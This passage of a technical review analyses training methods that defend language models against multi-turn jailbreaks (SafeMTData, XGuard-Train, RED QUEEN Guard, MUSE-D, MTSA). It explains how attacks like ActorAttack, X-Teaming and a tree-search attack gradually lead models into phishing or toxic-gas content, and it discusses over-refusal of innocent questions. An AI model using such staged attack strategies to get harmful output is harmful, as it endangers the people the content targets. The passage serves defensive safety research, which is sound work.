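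When the harmful reply is the rejected half of a DPO pair, the loss includes the log-probability of all its tokens, including those after the opening. DPO could still lower the probability mostly at the opening, but it does at least train on the harmful text. It also gives less weight to features the two replies share, such as the subject or a polite tone, whereas supervised fine-tuning reinforces every feature of the refusal.

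Collecting the rejected reply would take no extra work, because the judge has already identified it to replace it. Keeping it would turn each SafeMTData conversation into a proper preference pair with a shared prefix. However, the rejected reply would still come from DeepSeek, and the model in training might have failed in some other way.

Ren and colleagues did not test DPO, but they compared supervised fine-tuning with circuit breakers, which, like DPO, use harmful text in training. Their attack succeeded for 78.0% of goals against undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on the multi-turn data lowered this to 32.0%. Circuit breakers lowered it to 28.0% with single-turn data and to 16.5% with multi-turn data. Multi-turn data therefore made circuit breakers more effective, but even with single-turn data they did slightly better than fine-tuning on multi-turn data.

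### Helpful conversations in the mix

A model that trains only on refusals can reduce its loss by refusing everything. Ren and colleagues therefore mixed their data with UltraChat, a collection of ordinary helpful conversations, at a ratio of one part safety data to two parts helpful data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two amounts of safety data. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, MMLU tests general knowledge, HumanEval tests programming, and MT-Bench has a language model grade conversations out of 10:

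| Safety conversations | ASR (%) | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78 | 77.9 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 34 | 75.5 | 66.8 | 55.5 | 6.1 |
| 1,680 | 32 | 73.3 | 66.9 | 52.4 | 6.0 |

Nearly all the protection came from the first 500 conversations. Adding the other 1,180 lowered the ASR by two more points. That is probably about four goals, because the paper's HarmBench results come in half-point steps, which suggests a test of 200. The addition also lowered mathematics scores by another two points and programming scores by another three. The refusals may not have caused these losses, because the amount of UltraChat data grew in proportion and could itself have shifted the model away from its original training.

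RED QUEEN Guard contained no helpful data, yet the Llama3.1 models kept their scores. One likely reason is that DPO makes smaller updates as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, while supervised fine-tuning has no such limit. Another is the learning rate, which was twenty times higher in Ren and colleagues' experiment. The two studies also used different models and benchmarks, so this comparison can't separate the causes.

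None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal on harmless conversations that look like attacks. Random helpful conversations in the training data protect only weakly against it, because a model can often tell them from attacks by subject alone. In the password case, a better addition would be a conversation in which a real instructor asks about trustworthy notices and then requests a quiz for staff. This conversation has the same first three turns as the attack but should end in a helpful answer.

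### XGuard-Train and the problem of learning one attack

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, built XGuard-Train, a larger successor to SafeMTData with 30,695 conversations about 10,000 harmful goals, averaging 5.1 turns each. Each goal has two to five plans that specify who the user claims to be, the setting, and what each turn should achieve. The plans are looser than those of Ren and colleagues because the attacker writes each message after reading the target's last reply, rewrites it if the judge's score falls, and can extend a plan that fails. The target models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.

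XGuard-Train also replaces harmful replies with refusals and is meant for supervised fine-tuning. However, the prompt that generates the refusals covers only the reply to the last user message. An attack ends when a reply scores 5 out of 5, but a reply that scores 4 already contains explicitly prohibited content. In one published attack, the target's reply scored 4 at turn 2, and the attack succeeded at turn 3. Replacing only the turn 3 reply with a refusal would leave the turn 2 reply in the history. A strict version of the first-harmful-turn rule would have intervened at turn 2.

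To compare the datasets, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on general instructions alone and on mixtures with each safety dataset, again at one part safety data to two parts general data. They used 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train:

| Training data | ASR of X-Teaming (%) | ASR of ActorAttack (%) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 79.2 | 21.4 | 0.70 |
| with SafeMTData | 77.4 | 8.8 | 0.33 |
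| with XGuard-Train | 40.9 | 18.2 | 0.63 |

Each dataset worked best against the attack that had produced it. SafeMTData gave almost no protection against X-Teaming, and XGuard-Train gave little against ActorAttack despite its size and variety. On Llama-3.1-8B, each dataset again did better than the other against its own attack, but XGuard-Train also cut ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%, while SafeMTData cut it to 8.9%. The paper gives two sets of X-Teaming results for that model: 49.1% with SafeMTData and 22.6% with XGuard-Train in the text, but 93.7% and 52.2% in the table. According to a note to the table, its figures come from a longer search for successful attacks.

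A further test shows that protection can carry over to some attacks but not others. When Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SafeMTData, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 79.0% to 21.4% and Crescendo's from 60.0% to 12.0%, but X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. X-Teaming has an advantage because it tries ten plans of up to seven turns, whereas ActorAttack normally tries three conversations of up to five. Rahman and colleagues also chose X-Teaming's settings by experimenting on a SafeMTData-trained version of the same model. Crescendo's lower success rate is evidence that the model learned more than how to recognise ActorAttack's style.

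RED QUEEN Guard is more prone to this problem because its 11,200 pairs come from only 40 scripts. A model can satisfy almost every pair by refusing whenever a user reports someone else's plot and asks for an example plan, without judging whether the plan is dangerous. It might then refuse a teacher who says that pupils are planning a surprise party and asks what they might do.

Because the scripts have a blank for the action, this would be easy to test and correct. Researchers could insert harmless actions into the same scripts, mark the helpful answers as preferred, and hold out some whole scenarios for testing. The model would then have to base its response on the action as well as the story around it.

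### Replies that the model would not have given

Once a script exists, each attack requires only one reply from the target, and every model receives exactly the same words. Researchers can change a single element, as Jiang and colleagues did with the number of turns, and can use the same pairs to train models of different sizes. Even ActorBreaker, which is only partly scripted, needed fewer messages per goal on average than Crescendo in Ren and colleagues' tests (8.7 versus 11.8).

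The drawback is that the replies in the prefix don't come from the model being trained; in SafeMTData, they come from DeepSeek's model. At turn 3 of the password conversation, a Llama model might have described only in general terms how companies verify their notices. The attacker's request at turn 4 for a notice "with those qualities" would then have little to refer to. The data could also be missing the points in a conversation where the Llama model actually fails.

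How much the mismatch matters depends on how similarly models answer the early messages. Ren and colleagues' unmodified plans succeeded for 72.7% of goals even though the attacker model had only guessed the replies, so the mismatch may be modest, at least before training. In RED QUEEN, the assistant's early replies are mostly routine safety advice, which many models would give in similar words.

*MTSA* (2025), a later training method, argues that earlier automated attacks interact too little with the target and can't adapt to the conversation. This objection applies to both RED QUEEN Guard's training data and its test, since both use the prewritten assistant replies. The ASR of about 1% therefore doesn't show how the trained models would do if they wrote every reply themselves and the attacker responded to those replies. He and colleagues later used SafeMTData in such a setting, as a baseline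 for training against attackers that adapt from turn to turn.

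## Pairs from a search tree of attacks: MUSE-D

A scripted attack produces one conversation per plan, while a search tries many conversations for the same harmful goal and so also shows which of the attacker's messages tended to lead to a harmful answer. MUSE-D, the defence that Yan and colleagues built on their MUSE attack, uses these results to choose the turns for its preference pairs. The target model writes every reply in the search, so the prefixes contain its own words rather than text written by another model.

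### How the tree grows

MUSE uses Monte Carlo tree search. Each node is a conversation so far, and the root is the empty conversation. Each branch is a move by the attacker, such as raising a related subject or placing the question in a professional setting. An uncensored language model turns the move into a message, and the target replies. The search runs multiple four-step simulations for each goal.

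The first is selection. Starting at the root, the search follows the existing tree downwards and at each node takes the move with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCT}(c,m)=\frac{Q(c,m)}{N(c,m)}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(c)}{N(c,m)}}.$$

Here *c* is the conversation so far and *m* is a possible move. *N(c, m)* is the number of simulations that passed through the move, *Q(c, m)* is how many of those succeeded, and *N(c)* is the total number of visits to the node. The first term is the move's success rate. The second is a bonus for moves with few visits, and the constant λ sets its size. Without the bonus, the search would keep repeating the first move that happened to work.

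When selection reaches a node with no branches, expansion adds a branch. The attacker makes a new move, the target replies, and the longer conversation becomes a new node. Simulation then continues the conversation with randomly chosen moves until the attack succeeds or reaches the limit of five turns. These later turns do not become nodes. Finally, back-propagation adds one visit to every node on the path, and one success if the attack succeeded.

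To check whether an attack has succeeded, the search asks the target the original harmful question after every exchange. GPT-4o scores the answer for safety, and a score below 5 again counts as a success. If the attack has not succeeded, the search removes the test question and its answer before continuing the conversation. In the password example, the search would ask outright for the fraudulent e-mail after turns 1, 2 and 3. The target refuses this question in isolation, so a success shows that the preceding conversation changed its answer.

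### Endpoint pairs and intermediate pairs

With *q* for the original harmful question, MUSE-D's pairs from the ends of successful attacks and from the nodes along the way are as follows:

| | Endpoint pair | Intermediate pair |
|---|---|---|
| Context | $(u_1,a_1,\ldots,u_t,a_t,q)$ | $(u_1,a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},u_t)$ |
| Condition | the judge scores the answer to *q* below 5 | *Q/N* for the move at turn *t* exceeds a threshold τ |
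| Rejected reply | the harmful answer to *q* | the target's reply at turn *t* |
| Preferred reply | the target's own safer rewrite | the target's own safer rewrite |

Both replies in a pair share a context, so the ordinary DPO loss applies. Yan and colleagues use the risk scores from the search only to choose which turns enter the data. Their introduction describes weighting the training examples by these scores, but their loss contains no such weights.

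An endpoint pair always ends with the harmful question in plain words. The model already refuses that question on its own, so it could satisfy these pairs by learning to ignore the history and refuse as usual. That is useful, but narrower than what a pair at turn 4 of the password conversation would teach, because there the model has to work out from the earlier turns what the request amounts to.

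Intermediate pairs are meant to make the model careful before the harmful question arrives. At turn 3, the rejected reply would be the list of features that make employees trust a notice. To produce the preferred reply, Yan and colleagues show the model the conversation and the attacker's hidden goal, and ask for a safer answer to the last message that stresses safety. The rewrite might explain how staff can verify a notice. But the model in training sees only the innocent question, so it learns to give the guarded answer to anyone who asks it, including the course instructor. RED QUEEN Guard has the same mismatch, but there the user has at least asked for a harmful plan by the time the model answers. (Having the target write its own preferred replies also affects how DPO behaves, compared with borrowing them from another model.)

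### Six successes in ten visits, or one in one

The ratio *Q/N* is a poor guide when *N* is small. Suppose the search has run eleven simulations for the password goal. Ten began with the question about how companies announce changes to their computer systems, and six of those succeeded. The eleventh began with a question about staff newsletters and also succeeded. The ratios are 0.6 and 1.0, so the newsletter opening looks more dangerous. With a threshold of 0.7, only the newsletter opening would give a training pair.

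One successful simulation is weak evidence that an opening has a high success rate. If the true rate were only 30%, a single simulation would still succeed 30% of the time, while six or more successes in ten would occur only about 5% of the time. The 5% figure, unlike the 30%, assumes that the simulations are independent. They are not, because selection steers later ones towards branches that have already worked.

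The search formula includes this uncertainty, but the rule for choosing pairs does not. With λ = 1, the UCT values are 0.6 + 0.49 = 1.09 for the first opening and 1 + 1.55 = 2.55 for the second, so the search would try the newsletter opening again to learn more about it. For labelling, where a false alarm does harm, subtracting the bonus would be more cautious. This gives 0.11 and −0.55, which reverses the order. A simpler remedy is to require a minimum number of visits, or to add a few imaginary simulations to every node before taking the ratio. Adding one success and four failures turns 6 in 10 into 7 in 15, or 0.47, and 1 in 1 into 2 in 6, or 0.33.

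Visit counts in MUSE are probably usually small. Each simulation adds at most one node, and a new node starts with one visit. On HarmBench, a successful attack on Llama-3-8B took about 12 model calls on average. If the attacker's message, the target's reply, the answer to the test question and the judge's score each count as one call, a turn takes four calls, and 12 calls would cover about three turns. Yan and colleagues do not define a call or say how many simulations they ran to produce their training data, which may have come from larger trees.

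The rule's choice also depends on whether the search continues after a success. The published pseudocode marks a success but never clears the mark before the next simulation, so either reading is possible. If the search stops at its first success, *Q/N* for each node on the winning path is one divided by its number of visits. The newest node on that path then always has a ratio of 1 and every older node has at most 0.5, so the rule would select a turn only because the search added it last.

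### A score for the attacker's move

More simulations would make *Q/N* more precise, but it still would not measure how much the target's reply contributed to the harm. The tree branches only over the attacker's messages, because Yan and colleagues ran the target at temperature 0, where it always gives the same reply to the same conversation. The tree therefore contains no case in which the target answered the same message more carefully.

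If attacks on some goal succeed 60% of the time whatever the opening, every opening has a ratio near 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the overview of company announcements at turn 1 would then become a rejected reply, even though a more careful overview would not have changed the outcome.

One example attack in the MUSE paper shows how poorly a turn's score can reflect the safety of the reply at that turn. The attacker wants a text that persuades people to mix two household cleaning products that produce toxic gas when combined. At the second turn, the attacker asks about the dangers of mixing them. The target, Llama-3-70B, describes the dangers and tells the user never to do it. The attacker then asks the harmful question, and the model writes the text as a joke advertisement. If the search had given the second turn a high enough ratio, MUSE-D would have marked a correct safety warning as the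 rejected reply. This conversation comes from the attack tests, not the training data, but the selection rule cannot exclude such a case because the judge scores only the answer to the test question.

Conversely, a target may give a harmful reply to one of the attacker's intermediate messages, and no judge will examine it. If the ratio for that turn stays low, the reply remains in the prefixes of later pairs as ordinary history. Under Ren and colleagues' first-harmful-turn rule, a judge would at least read it.

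### A threshold that no node can pass

In their appendix, Yan and colleagues set the threshold τ to 5. Every simulation earns either 0 or 1, so *Q/N* can never exceed 1, and no node could qualify. Taken literally, the published rule yields no intermediate pairs, and MUSE-D would be DPO on endpoint pairs alone. τ is also 5 in the version published in the EMNLP proceedings.

The 5 is most likely a typo for 0.5, or the judge's cut-off of 5 out of 10 copied into the wrong place. The code might also average the judge's scores instead of counting successes, which would fit the paper's formal definition of an attack, where the reward can be any real number. But the judge gives high scores to safe answers, so "above 5" would then select the safe nodes unless the code also reversed the scale. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose a threshold without guidance from the paper, and that choice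 determines how many harmless-looking turns enter the training data.

### Results on three models

For the training data, Yan and colleagues took harmful goals from BeaverTails, the dataset that RED QUEEN also used, and ran the search against Llama-3-8B only. They then trained Llama-3-8B, the larger Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, with β = 0.4 and three passes through the data. The tests used HarmBench goals. Besides MUSE's own attack, they ran ActorAttack, which Ren and colleagues designed, and Chain of Attack (CoA), which breaks the goal into a sequence of smaller steps. The first three columns of results are ASR in per cent:

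| Model and training | CoA | ActorAttack | MUSE attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 11.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 | 7.14 |
| with DPO | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 6.96 |
| with MUSE-D | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.71 |
| Llama-3-70B, original | 11.0 | 13.0 | 44.5 | 7.98 |
| with DPO | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 7.98 |
| with MUSE-D | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 39.0 | 57.0 | 78.5 | 7.96 |
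| with DPO | 20.0 | 38.5 | 54.5 | 7.99 |
| with MUSE-D | 16.5 | 14.5 | 47.5 | 7.83 |

MUSE-D had the lowest ASR in all nine comparisons, but the DPO baseline achieved most of the reduction on its own. On Llama-3-8B, MUSE-D lowered the ASR of MUSE's attack by 34.5 points, compared with 32.5 for the DPO baseline. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reductions were 31 and 24 points.

The remaining differences are mostly small. The results are again in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 test goals, so the two-point difference between DPO and MUSE-D on Llama-3-8B is about four goals. On Llama-3-70B the differences are one, one and three goals. Yan and colleagues repeated their attack five times on untrained models, using a test set other than HarmBench, and found standard deviations of up to 1.8 points. They report no repeated training runs, which would add more variation. Only the difference for Qwen2.5-7B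 under ActorAttack, 38.5% against 14.5%, is clearly too large to be due to chance in the test.

MUSE-D also had the lowest MT-Bench score on every model. Llama-3-8B lost 0.43 points, more than twice its loss with the DPO baseline. MT-Bench is the only one of the four capability tests that grades open conversation, so it is the most likely to show the effect of training a model to answer innocent questions guardedly. On school mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science questions, MUSE-D stayed within about two points of the original models. Yan and colleagues claim no statistically significant decline in capability, but they report no significance test. They also did not measure over-refusal, the most likely side effect of the intermediate pairs.

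The MUSE-D models were also tested against four single-turn attacks, although their training data contained none. The training carried over much better to attacks in plain prose than to disguised requests. The success rate of PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewording a request in ordinary prose, fell from 9.5% to 0% on Llama-3-8B and from 19% to 2% on Qwen2.5-7B. For an attack that hides the request in computer code, the rate fell only from 27.5% to 26% on Llama-3-8B. For requests translated into other languages, it rose from 75% to 75.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. The tests leave out the DPO baseline, so they do not show whether the intermediate pairs contributed to the gains.

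### How much the intermediate pairs add

The comparison with DPO could answer that question if the two versions differed only in the intermediate pairs, but the paper does not say that they did. It calls the baseline "standard DPO" without specifying its training data, and it does not give the number of pairs for either version.

If the baseline used the endpoint pairs from the same search, the gap between the rows measures what the intermediate pairs added, which would be at most three points on the Llama models and a large improvement in one of three tests on Qwen2.5-7B. But the baseline might have used ordinary single-turn pairs from BeaverTails, in which case the gap would also include the benefit of training on conversations, and the endpoint pairs might account for the entire gap. MUSE-D may also have trained on more pairs than the baseline, as the turn version did in the Playpen experiment.

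Intermediate pairs may help most against ActorAttack. MUSE's attack and the endpoint pairs both end with the harmful question in plain words. ActorAttack approaches the goal through a series of related questions, so a model that has only learned to refuse the plain question is less prepared for it. The large gain on Qwen2.5-7B fits this explanation. But when He and colleagues retrained the same model on MUSE's published dataset, they found the reverse pattern, with an ASR of 30.8% under ActorAttack and 6.3% under MUSE's attack.

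The published results support DPO on data from attack searches, but not the more specific claim that pairs at earlier turns improve it. A proper test would compare training on endpoint pairs alone with training on the same total number of pairs, mixed from endpoints and earlier turns. It would also include harmless conversations that begin like attacks. The search already produces the pairs needed for both training runs.

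### When the judge is wrong

Every label in MUSE-D is based on GPT-4o's safety scores. GPT-4o scores each answer using only the harmful question and the answer, without the conversation. To check the scores, Yan and colleagues had three people assess 500 of the target models' replies. GPT-4o agreed with them 88.8% of the time at the cut-off of 5, compared with 84.2% at 4 and 80.2% at 6.

These figures probably make the judge look better than it is. According to the annotation guidelines, the annotators saw each reply already labeled "safe" or "unsafe" and had to say whether the label was right. They could read the judge's explanation while deciding, and people tend to accept a plausible label that comes with an argument. The labels were also based on the cut-off of 5, which gave that value an advantage over the others in the comparison.

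For training pairs, the most important error is a safe answer that the judge calls unsafe, because only answers labelled unsafe become endpoint pairs. Yan and colleagues do not report this error separately, but they give the judge's accuracy and F1 score at each of six cut-offs. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe replies that the judge found with the share of its unsafe labels that were correct. Together, the two measures imply that about 11% to 19% of the replies the judge called unsafe were safe according to the annotators.

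The share in the training data could be higher still, because the search continues until the judge flags a success. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, and its errors were independent, ten safe answers to the same question would produce at least one false success 40% of the time. One of the published successes against Qwen2.5-7B looks borderline. The reply promotes home-made cleaning products, which was the attack's goal, but also includes a warning not to mix household chemicals. The paper blanks out parts of the text, so it is hard to tell how harmful the original was.

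A false alarm of this kind produces a pair of two safe replies, and training makes the model less likely to give the original one. The pair is not reversed, as it would be if a judge chose between two replies and picked the harmful one, because MUSE-D always prefers the rewrite. The loss does not distinguish this pair from a genuine one and, at the start of training, pushes the two replies apart just as strongly. Since the rewrite follows an instruction to stress safety, the consistent difference is that the preferred reply is more cautious. Many such pairs would teach the model that an adequate refusal or a careful partial answer is still too helpful.

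A pair is truly reversed only if the rewrite is more harmful than the original reply. This is possible because Llama-3-8B wrote each rewrite with a conversation in its context that had just led it to give a harmful answer. The paper describes no check of the rewrites, though running each one through the same judge would take only one more call per pair.

Errors spread further in intermediate pairs, because back-propagation credits a success to every node on the path. One false success raises *Q/N* by 0.1 at a node with ten visits, but from 0 to 1 at a node with a single visit. In the second case, one mistake about the answer to the harmful question is enough to turn a harmless reply several turns earlier into a rejected one. If the judge instead passes a harmful answer, the damage is smaller, because the search discards the answer and continues, and the dataset only loses a pair.

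### Training Qwen on Llama's conversations

Yan and colleagues reused the search tree from Llama-3-8B for the other two models. This avoids growing a new tree for each model, but the prefixes, rejected replies and weak points all belong to Llama-3-8B. The search also shifts the subject matter towards goals on which its target fails. In their chart, non-violent unethical behaviour makes up 19% of the original BeaverTails data and 31% of the generated data, while financial crime and theft falls from 10% to 4%, though they describe the two distributions as matching. The generated data would therefore contain few pairs to correct a model that was more easily led into fraud than Llama-3-8B.

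The benefit carried over well within the Llama family. MUSE-D cut the success rate of MUSE's attack by 96% on Llama-3-8B and 88% on Llama-3-70B, but only 39% on Qwen2.5-7B. The DPO baseline shows the same pattern, with cuts of 90%, 84% and 31%, so the intermediate pairs are not the cause. A plausible reason is that the two Llama models answer in similar ways and comply with attacks at similar points, while Qwen2.5-7B would often have answered differently. Training Qwen against harmful answers it was unlikely to give does little to prevent the ones it does give. Reused data is also at a disadvantage in this test, because MUSE's attack runs a new search on each trained model and can find weaknesses that the Llama conversations didn't cover.

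Qwen2.5-7B was also by far the weakest of the three models before training, so it might have remained weaker wherever the training data came from. To separate the two explanations, one would have to run the search against Qwen2.5-7B itself and train it on the results. This would not have taken much compute, since a successful HarmBench attack on Qwen2.5-7B took six model calls on average, half as many as on Llama-3-8B.

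## Pairs judged by how the conversation continues: MTSA

MUSE-D's search varies the attacker's messages but never tries a second reply from the target, so it can't show whether a different answer at turn 3 would have prevented the harm at turn 4. In *MTSA* (Multi-Turn Safety Alignment), Guo, Li and colleagues test this by taking two replies to the same message, continuing the conversation separately from each, and comparing how the two conversations end.

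### Two replies, two continuations

The attacker is a copy of Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, which Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned on 100 example attacks. It writes a short plan before each message. Training then runs for three rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. The researchers draw 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts at random.
2. For each attack goal, the attacker and the target talk for up to five turns.
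3. At a turn where the target's reply was harmful, the target produces an alternative. In the first round it rewrites the harmful reply under an instruction to be safe. In later rounds it samples several new replies without that help.
4. The conversation continues to its end from each reply.
5. A reward model scores each finished conversation, and the replies that led to the highest and lowest scores form the pair.
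6. Both models train on their pairs, and the next round starts with the updated models.

In the password conversation, the branch turn would be turn 4. One continuation follows the fraudulent notice, and the other follows a safer reply, perhaps a notice that sends staff to the company's usual login page without asking for a password. The attacker then makes its turn 5 request in both versions, and the reward depends on how each version ends.

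The continuation has to run without the safety instruction from step 3, because otherwise a good ending could be due to the instruction rather than the reply. Guo and colleagues do not say whether they removed the instruction or how they turned the 1,000 harmless prompts into pairs.

### What the reward measures

The target's reward comes from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that scores several qualities of an answer and combines the scores using context-dependent weights. Guo and colleagues use it to balance safety and helpfulness, so that a model can't get the best score by refusing everything.

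Two equally harmless replies can receive different scores because each reply is scored by how the conversation ends. If the list of convincing features at turn 3 leads to the fraudulent notice, and the advice on checking a notice does not, the list gets the lower reward.

However, MTSA may rarely produce such pairs. Its published procedure starts new continuations from turns that were already harmful. In this example, that means turn 4, where a judge could have told the two replies apart anyway. REFUEL, the method by Gao and colleagues that MTSA adapts, picks the branch turn at random, so it would sometimes pick turn 3. Guo and colleagues do not say how they identify harmful turns, and a low threshold might include some latent-risk turns.

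Combining safety with helpfulness also makes the result sensitive to their weights. Suppose a conversation that ends in a flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while one that ends in the fraudulent notice scores 0 and 0.9. With equal weights, the refusal scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.45. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.6, the harmful ending scores higher, at 0.54 to 0.52, and training would favour the reply that led to it. ArmoRM's weights vary with context to avoid such mistakes, but Guo and colleagues do not report how often its ranking agreed with a safety judge. In their notation, the reward model is also given only the conversation and not the attacker's goal, which makes a well-disguised successful attack harder to recognise.

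### Regression instead of DPO

DPO takes into account only which of two replies is preferred. MTSA trains the target model with a loss that also uses the size of the difference between their rewards. It uses DPO only to train the attacker, on pairs of alternative messages at the same point in a conversation.

The target's loss comes from REFUEL. Let *Q(h, a)* be the final reward to expect if the model gives reply *a* after prefix *h* and then continues as it currently does. Gao and colleagues put *Q* in the place of the reward in the formula behind DPO. The reference model is now the target as it stood at the start of the round, and $\rho$ is again $\beta$ times the change in a reply's log-probability. For two replies to the same prefix, the constant *Z(h)* cancels, and the optimal policy satisfies

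$$\rho_*(a\mid h)-\rho_*(a'\mid h)=Q(h,a)-Q(h,a').$$

The left side is the margin of the pair. The right side is unknown, but the reward at the end of one continuation equals *Q* on average. The difference between the two final rewards, *R* and *R′*, can therefore stand in for the difference in *Q*, and training fits the margin to it by least squares. With $\Delta_\theta$ for the margin, and *a* as the reply with the better ending, DPO's loss and the loss that Guo and colleagues give for the target are

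$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{future}}=\bigl(\Delta_\theta-(R-R')\bigr)^2.$$

The table compares them for two pairs, one with very different endings and one with similar endings. The "push" is the negative slope of the loss, which measures how strongly training would increase the margin. If the push is negative, training would reduce the margin. The margin of 1.3 comes from the first DPO example.

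| Final rewards | Margin | DPO loss | DPO push | Regression loss | Regression push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.60 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 1.44 | −2.40 |

DPO treats the two pairs identically and always pushes the margin wider. Regression sets a target margin of 0.8 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second, and it reduces any margin that exceeds its target. This suits latent-risk turns, where the right correction is often small. If the list of features makes harm only slightly more likely, training should make the model only slightly less likely to give it.

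The drawback is that the scale of the reward now matters. Doubling every reward would leave DPO's result unchanged but would double the target margins in the regression. Guo and colleagues report $\beta=0.1$ for their iterative training, but they write the target's loss with $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$ and give no value for it. Anyone who reimplements MTSA has to find a suitable scale by experiment.

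### The luck of a single continuation

A single continuation is a noisy measure of a reply. Suppose that 80% of continuations after reply A end safely and 50% after reply B, and that a safe ending scores 1 and a harmful one 0. The true difference in average score is 0.3. With one continuation from each reply, A scores higher 40% of the time, B scores higher 10% of the time, and they tie 50% of the time. The measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.64, about twice the true difference. Averaging over ten continuations from each reply would reduce it to 0.20.

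REFUEL tolerates this noise because least squares fits an average. If the data contain many similar pairs, lucky and unlucky endings cancel out, and the margin settles near 0.3. Luck in the attacker's later messages biases the loss for whole conversations, but here it only adds noise. The averaging has to happen across similar pairs, though, because no exact pair appears many times in training. With 600 attack goals per round, there may be few similar pairs for any one kind of turn.

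MTSA also weakens the argument by keeping only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring conversations, which favours pairs whose scores are extreme by chance. If the selection discarded all ties between A and B, the average difference in the remaining pairs would be 0.6, twice the true value, and training would overcorrect. Choosing the replies first and then scoring them with new continuations would fix this.

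A reply's score also depends on the attacker that continues the conversation. A weak attacker fails after almost any reply, so all replies get similar scores. This is one reason to improve the attacker along with the target.

### Results after three rounds

Guo and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-2-7B-Chat as targets. The table gives the results for Zephyr. The MTSA attacker is the version from the third round in every row, and the three attack columns show ASR in per cent:

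| Zephyr-7B-beta | MTSA attacker | ActorAttack | RED QUEEN | MT-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 74.5 | 43.5 | 57.5 | 6.76 | 0.283 |
| after round 1 | 42.5 | 24.5 | 31.0 | 6.72 | 0.246 |
| after round 2 | 30.5 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 6.74 | 0.235 |
| after round 3 | 23.5 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 6.78 | 0.231 |

On Llama-2, the MTSA attacker's success rate fell from 50.5% to 24.0%, and the model's MT-Bench score fell from 5.64 to 5.57. Zephyr's MT-Bench score stayed at about 6.8 over three rounds of safety training, so the training did little visible damage to ordinary conversation.

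MTSA protected about as well against ActorAttack and RED QUEEN as against its own attacker, with reductions of 71%, 66% and 68%. SafeMTData and XGuard-Train had each protected mainly against the attack used to produce them. This may be because an attacker that adapts to the target's replies produces more varied training data than one that follows a plan. However, RED QUEEN was not entirely new to MTSA. In the example conversation used to teach MTSA's attacker its style, the user poses as a police officer investigating a crime, which is also one of RED QUEEN's scenarios.

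The test goals may also overlap with the training goals. Guo and colleagues tested on 200 goals from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, 317 of which were also in the pool of training goals. They do not say that they kept the two sets apart. If they drew the test goals at random from all 520, about 120 of the 200 would have been in the training pool.

An attack counts as a success only if GPT-4o gives a reply the highest harm score, 5 out of 5, so partly harmful replies count as failed attacks. In one published example of a successful defence, the attacker wants a program that steals personal data. In two replies, the trained target declines to support such activity, then describes how criminals do it. GPT-4o scored these replies 2 and 3, so the attack failed. The published text breaks off before the details, so the replies may have been general. But a model that learned to put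 a disclaimer before much the same content would also score well on this test.

### Did over-refusal rise or fall?

Guo and colleagues report seemingly conflicting results on false refusals. In the text, they say the false-refusal rate rose by 5.62%. In their results table, the XSTest column, which they describe as their measure of incorrect refusals, falls from 0.283 to 0.231, with lower values marked as better. If the column is a false-refusal rate, it fell by about five percentage points.

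The two figures may measure different things. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. A model that refused more of both kinds would make more mistakes on the safe prompts but fewer on the unsafe ones, so its error rate over all 450 prompts could fall. This would also explain why the column improved for every safety method in the comparison, including two that clearly made the model less helpful on other tests. Guo and colleagues do not define the column precisely enough to confirm this.

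This question is unresolved, so the results do not yet support the claim that MTSA avoids over-refusal. In any case, XSTest contains only single messages, so it would miss over-refusal in harmless conversations that begin like attacks.

### The comparison with DPO

MTSA replaces DPO's loss for the target model, and Guo and colleagues compare their method with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and IPO (identity preference optimization). Like MTSA's loss, IPO fits the margin to a target value by least squares, but it uses the same value for every pair. They plot how often each trained model beat the original model on safety and on helpfulness, and the model after three rounds of MTSA did best on both.

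The MTSA paper gives no figures for this comparison and no ASR for the DPO and IPO models. It also doesn't specify whether those models trained on the same pairs or for the same number of rounds. If DPO trained for one round on pairs from existing conversations and MTSA trained for three rounds on pairs from new ones, the extra data could explain MTSA's whole advantage. If all methods used the same pairs, the gap between IPO and MTSA would be the most informative result, because it would show the value of a target that varies with the reward.

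### Counting tokens

Guo and colleagues also compare MTSA's token use with that of training only on the last turn. The baseline uses 1,792 training tokens. MTSA uses 1,176 training tokens plus 982 for the new continuations, a total of 2,158, which is 366 tokens (20%) more than the baseline. The paper gives the increase as 16.96%, which comes from dividing by MTSA's total instead of the baseline's.

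A token count is a rough guide to the amount of computation. Training on a token takes about three times as many arithmetic operations as generating one, so MTSA would use slightly fewer operations than the baseline. However, generation is slow because the model produces tokens one after another, and Guo and colleagues list sampling time among the method's limitations. Their token count also appears to leave out the original conversations, the reward model and the training of the attacker.

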